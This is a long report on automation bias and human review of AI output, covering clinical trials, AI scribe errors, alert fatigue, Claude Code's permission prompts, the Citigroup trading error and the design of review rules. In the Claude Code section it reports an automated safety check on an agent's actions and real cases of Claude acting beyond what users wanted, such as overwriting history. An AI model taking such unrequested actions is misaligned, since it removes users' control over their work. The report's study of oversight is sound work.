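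Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At the start, they did worse than the AI, which was then right 90% of the time, so they were overruling some correct recommendations. Later they did better than the AI but worse than the second group did before seeing any recommendation. Those unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the recordings hadn't become much harder and the participants hadn't simply become tired.

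In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each mistake was also an agreement with the AI. Participants agreed with it on 42% of the recordings. This is a rough measure of deference, because they would have got some of those recordings wrong without the AI.

Few people noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%), three from each group, reported it without prompting. The number rose to 18 (37.5%) when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

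The artificial setting could have made the task easier or harder than real oversight. Participants had no patient to examine or vital signs to consult, and 45.8% had no professional experience, although statistical checks found no effect of experience on the results. On the other hand, real malfunctions are often subtler than an AI that is wrong ten times in a row. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined useless recommendations with mismatched images, so the researchers couldn't separate their effects.

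### Why judging first did not help

Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is meant to prevent *anchoring*, in which they start from the AI's answer and look mainly for evidence that supports it. It also gives them an answer of their own to defend. Huang and colleagues' proposed protocol for accountants relies on this idea, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI.

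The heart-sound experiment found no benefit from judging before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had 24 people, and individuals varied widely, so a gap of that size in a single block could be due to chance. The result doesn't prove that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in this task unlikely.

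Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants accepted wrong AI output because they lost confidence in their own answers. As the AI got worse, it disagreed with participants more often, and each disagreement could mean that either the AI or the participant was failing. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate but had no comparable figure for themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Many then switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

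Skitka distinguished people who never look at the other evidence from people who look at it but give it less weight than the machine's output. Requiring reviewers to make their own judgement first ensures that they look at the evidence, but they may still trust the machine's output more. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists read mammograms alone before seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

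It might help to show reviewers their own past accuracy, or the AI's accuracy from last week instead of from its original validation, but the experiment didn't test either. The first judgements were still useful for measurement, because Schlicker and colleagues could tell that the AI was making people perform worse than they did on their own only because half the participants had answered before seeing its recommendation. They add that answering first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time per case.

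### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A language model can output a fluent justification with its answer, which gives a reviewer more to weigh than the word "abnormal". In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

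Assessors scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

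All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial shows that such a course doesn't prevent automation bias, but it can't show whether the course reduced it, because every participant was trained. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the doctors who received wrong advice may have done as well as they would have alone. An experiment with 223 health professionals, cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include that comparison, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

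Better evidence supports marks that show uncertainty. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a similar trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average from three other language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

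Unlike a general warning, the traffic light shows which cases need more review time. But if the other models make the same mistake, the light turns green and the reviewer may check even less. The trial introduced the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so its results don't separate their effects.

Both trials planted errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. At real error rates, people who use AI can do better overall, as the students in the flight simulator did. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Rarer errors do less total harm, but reviewers may also check less when errors are rare, as in Lijo's model, and their attention may decline further over hundreds of similar prompts.

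### Errors waiting in AI scribe notes

The experiments used errors that researchers had planted. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead examined the errors a doctor faces when signing an ordinary draft. The study ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. An AI model flagged 5,898 possible errors in the notes as important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then checked each one against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so, and a third model settled disagreements.

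After this process, 618 findings remained in 177 (31.3%) of the notes. A doctor among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 findings in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the two clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, which suggests the process was stricter than a doctor would be.

To measure the effect of this strictness, Fox and colleagues reviewed the candidates from 115 of the notes again. The strict process found at least one error in 28% of these notes. One of the two models, working alone under the same strict instruction, found errors in 55% of the same notes. The other model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, found errors in 97%.

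A catch rate also depends on what counts as an error. If a hospital counts only errors that could change treatment, its doctors may catch most of them. If it also counts text under the wrong heading, the same doctors reviewing the same drafts will seem to miss far more. The hospital has to settle on one definition of an error before it compares reviewers or products, or measures the catch rate with seeded errors.

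The table shows the six largest groups of findings. Some findings duplicate others, and Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings correspond to about 265 distinct errors.

| Type of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | The note gave half the paracetamol dose that the clinician had specified |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
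| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The note kept the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | A note of a telephone call contained physical examination findings |
| Plans recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing that staff still had to book appeared as completed |

Most of these errors look like ordinary clinical writing. Fox and colleagues expect doctors to overlook them easily, but didn't measure what doctors catch. They recommend that doctors look closely at five things before signing: allergies and medicines, examination findings, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans described as completed. This short list is easier to follow than an instruction to "review carefully", but it could encourage doctors to skip the rest of the note.

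The 31.3% cannot be taken as the error rate for hospitals generally. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which could have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%. The audit also had no clinician-written notes for comparison. In a scribe vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

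### What a doctor's edits reveal

Hospitals can't repeat such an audit for every note, but they can easily count how many words doctors change. Doctors in the Davis pilot changed few words, which could have meant either that the drafts were good or that the doctors reviewed them poorly.

Suppose two doctors each sign 200 drafts and correct 12 of them, leaving 94% unedited. The first doctor's scribe made errors in 15 drafts, so she caught 80% of the bad drafts and let 3 through. The second doctor's scribe made errors in 60 drafts, so he caught 20% and let 48 through. The correction rate is the draft error rate multiplied by the catch rate, so a hospital that knows only the correction rate can't work out either of the other two.

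Doctors also rewrite text that contains no errors. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the average share of words a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, about four times as much as family doctors, but reported no quality concerns in any of the 26 drafts they assessed. In this small sample, heavy editing was not a sign of bad drafts.

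For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Seventeen mentioned editing to correct factual errors, while 26 mentioned making notes more professional or quicker to read, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidence requirements. Some of the factual errors were serious, such as an AI scribe recording a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. Clinicians also complained that drafts turned "possibly" in the conversation into a definite diagnosis.

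There is good evidence that clinicians correct the substance of AI drafts. The same research group compared drafts with final versions in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Of 713 edited passages from 200 notes, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medicines. Only 7.2% involved tone or certainty. In a typical correction, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. However, the researchers selected only edited notes, so the study can't show how many errors remained or how many drafts nobody checked.

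According to O'Kane and colleagues, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by older dictation software from 63.6% to 7.8%. This improvement may not carry over to AI scribes, because an invented examination reads like a real one and is harder to notice than a misheard word, which often makes a sentence look odd.

Clinicians reject most AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes trials in working record systems where clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one of those trials, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. Reviewers may be more willing to reject output that is easy to replace. A clinician can ignore a draft reply and type two sentences instead, but a doctor who discards a scribe's note has to write the whole note.

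Editing time is also an incomplete measure of review. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes from 14 emergency departments. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in an AI-assisted note but spent about as long editing it as they spent revising a conventional note. This suggests that they were working on the drafts and not merely clicking to approve them. But timing began only when a clinician typed or placed the cursor in the text, and the researchers excluded notes with an editing time of zero as implausible. The comparison therefore omits the notes an auditor would most want to see, those that someone signed without touching.

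### Source links

A *source link* connects a sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript or chart that supports it, so the reviewer can check it with one click. Source links may make reviewers less likely to accept wrong output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor who would never replay a 15-minute recording might read two lines of transcript.

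There is little direct evidence on whether source links help reviewers catch more errors. The closest evidence, which is discouraging, concerns explanations. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed a case alone, then saw a language model's answer, and then its reasoning. When the answer was misleading, physicians remained influenced by it after seeing the reasoning. The estimates were very imprecise, and a model's reasoning differs from a transcript because the model produces it to support its own answer, while a transcript records what people said.

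Even a link to the right passage can mislead a reviewer. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately switched to a wrist brace. Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as treatment given. A link from that sentence would lead to the clinician's mention of a thumb splint, and a reviewer who stopped reading there would take it as confirmation. The software should therefore show a few lines on either side of the linked passage.

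Source links are most useful for catching invented content, because an unsupported sentence should have no source passage to link to. They don't help reviewers catch omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence in the draft to attach a link to.

### Why omissions are hardest to see

Nothing in the draft shows that a symptom is missing, so the doctor has to remember it while reading a note that looks complete. Reading the draft may even worsen the doctor's memory of the visit, since the pilots in Mosier's study remembered signals that had never appeared.

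Omissions are also difficult for AI reviewers to assess. In the scribe audit, the strict process confirmed 24.6% of the suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A model can search the transcript for an invented fact, but it has to judge whether a missing one was important enough to belong in the note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 rejected omissions and found that in 10 of them the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Whether that counts as an omission depends on where the next reader looks. Someone who reads only the allergy list could miss a penicillin allergy recorded in the patient's history.

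These judgements affect published error rates. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier studies with human reviewers. When Fox and colleagues instead counted notes with at least one omission, the rate was 15.4%, close to the 18% that doctors reported at Davis.

Fox and colleagues also summarise a companion study of AI models as automatic checkers. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, ordinary checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at recognising notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at recognising notes with omissions. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. With either version, most notes with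 omissions would still reach the doctor without a warning.

A doctor could work in the same order by jotting down the main symptoms, the diagnosis and the plan before opening the draft, then checking that the draft includes each one. The aim would be to catch omissions, which the heart-sound experiment didn't test because its participants only chose between two answers. This would use some of the time the scribe saves, and it would work best straight after the visit, while the doctor still remembers what the patient said.

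## How repeated approval becomes a habit

Most experiments on automation bias give each participant between six and a hundred cases. A doctor with a full clinic may sign a hundred AI-drafted notes in a week, and an accountant may approve 300 accruals at the end of a month. People who would read a single draft carefully can end up approving them by reflex. They respond less to a prompt the more often they see it, they miss more errors when errors are rare, and they learn from experience that approving is nearly always right.

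### Repetition, rare errors and experience

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. It doesn't depend on trusting the AI. Much of the evidence from hospitals concerns alerts, the warnings that appear while clinicians work. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more alerts per patient visit. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of nurses in British hospitals in which those who received more than 20 alerts in a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. This is weak evidence that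 the number of alerts caused the difference, because nurses on busy wards probably get more alerts and have less time for each one.

The effect of rare errors is better established. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

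If these miss rates applied to 1,000 AI drafts, reviewers would let through 35 errors when 500 drafts were wrong and 3 when 10 were wrong. Better drafts would still mean fewer wrong entries in the record, but each remaining error would be about four times as likely to be approved. The exact rates probably don't apply to AI drafts, since finding a false sentence in a note is a different task from finding an object in a picture.

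Part of the explanation may be motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who nearly always answer "absent" can get used to giving that answer quickly, sometimes before they have finished looking. Another cause is inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on a search task where targets appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander.

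Simple remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including adding a second searcher and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped people find rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms. These results give little reason to expect much from an approval screen that disables the "Approve" button for five seconds, since that is also a way of forcing slower responses.

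Reviewers also learn from experience to approve. If 1% of drafts are wrong, about 60% of reviewers will see no wrong draft among their first 50, and someone who approves everything unread will be right 99% of the time. Rejecting a draft means several minutes of immediate extra work, while reviewers often hear of no consequences from approving a wrong one. For example, a doctor who signs a note with an invented aspirin instruction may never find out about the error.

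Reviewers who have seen a long run of correct drafts are right to expect the next one to be correct. But how carefully they should read it also depends on how much harm a wrong draft would do, and they can't judge that from how often earlier drafts were correct.

### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have long used a similar prompt. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another the patient takes, the ordering software displays an alert. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

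Many of these overrides are sensible, for example when the doctor already knows about the interaction and plans to monitor the patient. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are being careless. The reasons they enter are not much help either, because "will monitor", among the most common, could come from a doctor with a plan or from one who only wanted to dismiss the alert. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

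Researchers often call the problem *alert fatigue*, but few have defined it precisely enough to measure. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found a measurable definition in only one of the 22 systematic reviews they examined in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*. They point out that fatigue should produce similar override rates for all types of alert, because tired clinicians stop distinguishing between them. In one study they discuss, the rates varied considerably by type, which suggests that clinicians were misjudging particular alerts or that the alerts were badly designed. If so, showing more clearly how serious those alerts are might help more than showing fewer of them.

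Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. The same measure would suit an approval gate. A hospital could measure the share of wrong drafts its doctors catch in the first month after it introduces an AI scribe, then check whether that share has fallen by the sixth month.

Years of exposure to an alert don't always make overriding it a habit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with earlier use of such painkillers on record, perhaps because those patients had tolerated them, but only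 about 4% of those for other patients. The alert was specific to the patient and rare, at roughly nine a week across all the specialties in the study.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest direct measurement of habitual approval comes from programming. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding tool, used to ask permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which announced that an automated check was replacing most prompts, gives a figure of 97%.

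Most commands that a coding assistant proposes are safe, so even a careful user might approve 97% of them. To find out how many people would refuse a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

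Habituation would produce this fall, but the experiment can't separate habituation from the other causes. By the fiftieth prompt, testers had also learned that the window's contents were normally harmless. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, some of the fall would reflect differences between people.

Repetition during the session also can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. Some testers may have brought the habit from their own work, and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened in a test environment.

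With so many testers, chance would shift the overall refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to hospitals and banks. The testers took part as programmers, not as clinicians or bankers, and none was working on their own project. A doctor signing a note about a patient she has just seen has more reason to read carefully than they did. But a wrong dose in a well-written note is harder to notice than a destructive command. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the figures to justify a change to its own product, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly.

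The same users are much more critical when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, and they reject 39% of plans. A rejection doesn't mean the plan was dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach. But it is better to ask about a plan than a single command, because a plan describes something the user cares about, comes up less often, and changes the work that follows if it is rejected. In accounting software, the equivalent would be to ask Maria's manager about the method and total for a group of accruals before the AI agent prepares them, and also about individual entries that stand out.

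Many users had found ways to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If a record system has a similar setting for AI-drafted notes, some doctors will probably use it, and those notes will enter the chart without approval.

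### 711 warnings in one window

A person can also face hundreds of warnings at once, as a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage did on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm. This created an order for 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion. No AI model drafted the order.

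The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that relied on an outside price source. The source was unavailable, so the software multiplied the quantity by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This looked like the intended amount, and the trader continued.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Bank of England's regulatory arm, explains that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which traders couldn't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which they could. The most useful warning, about the basket's total value, was at the bottom of the list. It appeared only for baskets above $100 million, so its presence during an intended $58 million sale was a sign of a mistake. But it didn't give the total because of the missing prices.

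The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose the first without reading the whole list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final window showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm it. The trader noticed the problem and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then, Citigroup's systems had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the firm lost $48 million.

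Habit may have contributed to those clicks, but the misleading −58,000,000 was also a reason for the trader to think the order was right. Either way, the window made careless approval easy. One click dismissed hundreds of different warnings, and the trader did not have to look at the most important one. The PRA concluded that traders could click through the pop-ups "with ease". A better window would have put the total at the top and made the trader type it in.

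A fixed limit would have prevented the sale even if nobody had read the warnings. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. Eleven days after the error, the firm added one at $4 billion. No ordinary sale by the London desk would come close to that limit, so the software could reject a $444 billion order without asking anyone to approve it.

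### When a review is worth its cost

If people approve by habit because they see too many prompts, the obvious remedy is to ask them less often. An organisation then needs a rule for choosing which drafts to send to a person. A simple one is to send a draft if the loss that review can be expected to prevent is greater than the cost of the review:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the draft is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong draft, L is the loss if a wrong draft gets through, and c is the cost of the review.

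Suppose an AI prepares 200 ledger entries a day, 180 small and 20 large, and an accountant's time costs $1 a minute. Under Lijo's formula for review time, a two-minute review catches about 33% of errors if κ is 5 minutes, his illustrative value. The entry counts, the $1 rate and the two-minute review are invented for this example.

| | Small entry | Large entry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 2% | 5% |
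| Loss if the error gets through | $50 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss prevented by a two-minute review | $0.33 | $165 |
| Cost of the review | $2 | $2 |
| Send to a person? | No | Yes |

If the accountant spends two minutes on each of the 200 entries, review takes 400 minutes and prevents an expected loss of about $3,360. If she spends ten minutes on each large entry and skips the small ones, review takes 200 minutes, her catch rate rises to about 86%, and she prevents an expected loss of about $8,650. Skipping the small entries adds only about $59 in expected losses.

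This comparison counts only the effect of time. Errors would also be more common in the accountant's queue, at 5% of entries instead of 2.3%, and she would see a tenth as many prompts, so habit should affect her less. Each small entry added to her queue would therefore take up her time and also reduce the attention she gives the large ones.

If the accountant also wrongly changes 1% of the correct small entries, and each wrong change costs $50, the expected loss is $0.49 per entry. That is more than the $0.33 that review prevents, so reviewing these entries would do more harm than good even if it were free.

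The rule can justify keeping a human reviewer even when the AI is very good. If the accountant catches 33% of errors, a two-minute review that costs $2 is worthwhile for a $10,000 entry when more than about 0.06% of such entries are wrong. If habit has reduced her catch rate to 5%, the error rate has to be above 0.4%.

The hardest part is choosing the inputs. L should include harm to patients, applicants and customers as well as the organisation's own losses, or the rule will leave out reviews that protect other people. Errors may also share a cause. If a software fault makes all 180 small entries wrong on the same day, the loss is $9,000, nearly as much as from one large error. The company should still check a random sample of the entries it doesn't review. A hospital that has promised human approval of every note can still use the rule to decide how much time doctors should spend on each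 one.

Asking for approval less often also saves less work than it might seem, because the drafts left for people tend to be the difficult ones. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) gives an example in which 20% of cases go to people. If those cases take twice as long as average, they account for 40% of the original work. If they then take 50% longer than before, they account for 60% of it. A manager who cut the review team by 80% would leave the remaining reviewers with far too much to do, and they would probably start approving by reflex again.

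### Sorting items by risk

Organisations usually apply such a rule by sorting items into a few risk tiers instead of doing a calculation for each item. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital whose software sorts prescription problems into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 0.99%. Doctors may have been more willing to agree with alerts about serious problems, which could explain some of the difference.

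The 52,146 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions. A hospital that downgrades an alert to a reminder is in effect allowing that type of error, so it should consider the change as carefully as it would consider removing the alert.

Another useful basis for tiers is how easily a mistake can be undone. In the design Anthropic describes, Claude Code's automated mode lets the assistant read files without a check. It can also edit files in the user's project without one, because the user can see and reverse those changes later. Most other actions, such as sending data elsewhere, go through an automated check. Under a similar scheme for clinical records, an AI tool could revise its own draft freely, but a signed note or active order would be in the highest tier because other people may act on it before anyone corrects it.

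### What happens when software skips reviews

Bindschaedler and colleagues, who designed the guarded commit, used records of past decisions to estimate the effect of skipping reviews. In one version of the test, software reused an earlier decision when exactly the same case came up again. In another, it also approved some new items under a fixed rule. They then counted how often the software's decision differed from the human reviewer's.

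| Past decisions | Method | Reviews skipped | Disagreement across all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Reuse only | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Translations | Reuse and rule | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Code changes | Reuse only | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Code changes | Reuse and rule | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Writing suggestions | Reuse only | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The translation rule skipped review only for short passages on low-risk subjects that had passed automatic checks of terminology and structure, but it doubled the disagreement with human reviewers. It skipped an extra 8.2% of reviews and added 5.2 percentage points of disagreement, so reviewers had made a different decision in about 63% of the cases it skipped.

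A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean there was an error. A keyword search could classify only 13.8% of 25,004 disagreements. In nearly all of those, reviewers had smoothed awkward phrasing or moved words around, and only 145 involved the choice of technical terms. Such edits may matter little to a reader, but the automatic checks weren't designed to detect awkward phrasing, so text could pass them and still be awkward. Similarly, a rule that checked clinic notes only for spelling and headings would miss invented symptoms.

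For code, the rule skipped review of changes that affected only documentation, and it added very little disagreement with the human reviewers. Agreement with past approvals is good evidence for a rule only if the reviewers were reading what they approved. If they had been approving documentation changes by habit, software that approved them automatically would have agreed with them just as often.

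Filters trained on past behaviour can have the same problem. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine-learning model that predicted with 91–96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override, so that a hospital could remove them. The paper also notes that doctors disagree about which alerts are safe to remove and that some of the filtered ones might be important. If doctors have stopped reading a type of alert, a model trained on their overrides will learn to hide it. To avoid this, someone has to judge a sample of the overrides independently before the hospital trains the model.

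### Automated checks in place of people

A more radical option is to let software make the approval decision. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a second AI model that checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that people had approved. People refused 143, only 6 of which auto mode had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%). A person who approves by habit therefore adds almost nothing to a good automated check, and the 110 commands that got past both would have gone ahead with an official human approval.

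Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work in each. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

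Automated checks work less well when the danger isn't obvious from the action itself. In an earlier test on 52 real actions by Claude that went beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the risk but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work may not include permission to overwrite its history.

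Errors in official records are often of this less obvious kind, like the invented aspirin instruction. Software can compare the note with the transcript, but the automatic checkers that Fox and colleagues describe miss most notes with omissions. The doctor also has information that isn't available to the scribe or the checker, such as what the patient pointed at or what she decided after the recording ended.

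Programmers who approved nearly every command still rejected 39% of plans, and clinicians kept responding to a rare, specific alert for five years, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily make people useless as reviewers. Human review of consequential entries is worth keeping if the organisation makes review requests rare and specific enough for people to take them seriously. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

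A general ledger could have hard limits on amounts, an automated comparison of every entry with its invoice, and a human decision on large or unusual entries. A hospital that has promised to have a doctor approve every note can keep the signature and use automated checks to direct the doctor's attention, for instance by prompting her to confirm a new medicine that isn't in the transcript. If the software prompts her about every medicine, she will soon confirm them all by reflex. If it prompts her only when something looks wrong, she may stop reading the unmarked lines, so the hospital also has to measure how many errors she catches there.

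## Batch approval and review under time pressure

Even a careful reviewer will approve drafts unread when there are too many to read in the working day. Employers often respond by letting reviewers approve in bulk or by expecting them to work faster.

### Forms of batch approval

To review a draft, a person needs to see the evidence for it, decide on that draft individually, and have enough time to do both. Each form of batch work removes at least one of these conditions.

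| Form | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Select-all signing | A doctor ticks one box above 40 unsigned notes and presses "Sign" | The evidence and the separate decisions, since the doctor doesn't have to open any note |
| One signature over a list | A finance manager signs a list of 300 accruals that shows only suppliers and amounts | The separate decisions and the contracts behind the amounts |
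| End-of-day queue | A doctor opens and signs 25 notes after the last patient has left | Time, and much of the doctor's memory of the visits |
| Rapid single approvals | A claims reviewer with a target of 100 an hour opens and approves each claim | Time, since each claim gets 36 seconds |

A guarded commit doesn't prevent any of these. One click on "Sign" can create a valid approval record for each of the 40 notes, with the right doctor and the right hash. Forty signatures in the same second would look suspicious in the audit log. Rapid single approvals are harder to spot because each has its own timestamp, so the log looks much like one of careful review. Software that allows batch signing should record which approvals came from the same click.

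Approving a list is sometimes a better check than approving each entry separately. A manager who sees all 300 accruals together can compare the total with last month's and may notice that a regular supplier is missing, which nobody could notice from a single entry. But the signature is then evidence that the manager reviewed the list, not the contracts behind the accruals.

### The foreclosure affidavits of 2010

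In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the borrower owes, and the judge may rely on it to decide the case without a trial. In June 2010, a lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, a borrower in Maine, questioned the man who had signed the affidavit in her case. The transcript, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), describes how GMAC Mortgage produced these documents:

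1. An outside law firm wrote the affidavit, including the figures, and uploaded it.
2. Stephan's team of 14 printed it and stamped his name and title on it. They did not check the figures.
3. The team brought him the documents in folders, about 400 a day in total, and he signed them.
4. The team had a notary complete each affidavit and sent it back to the law firm by courier.

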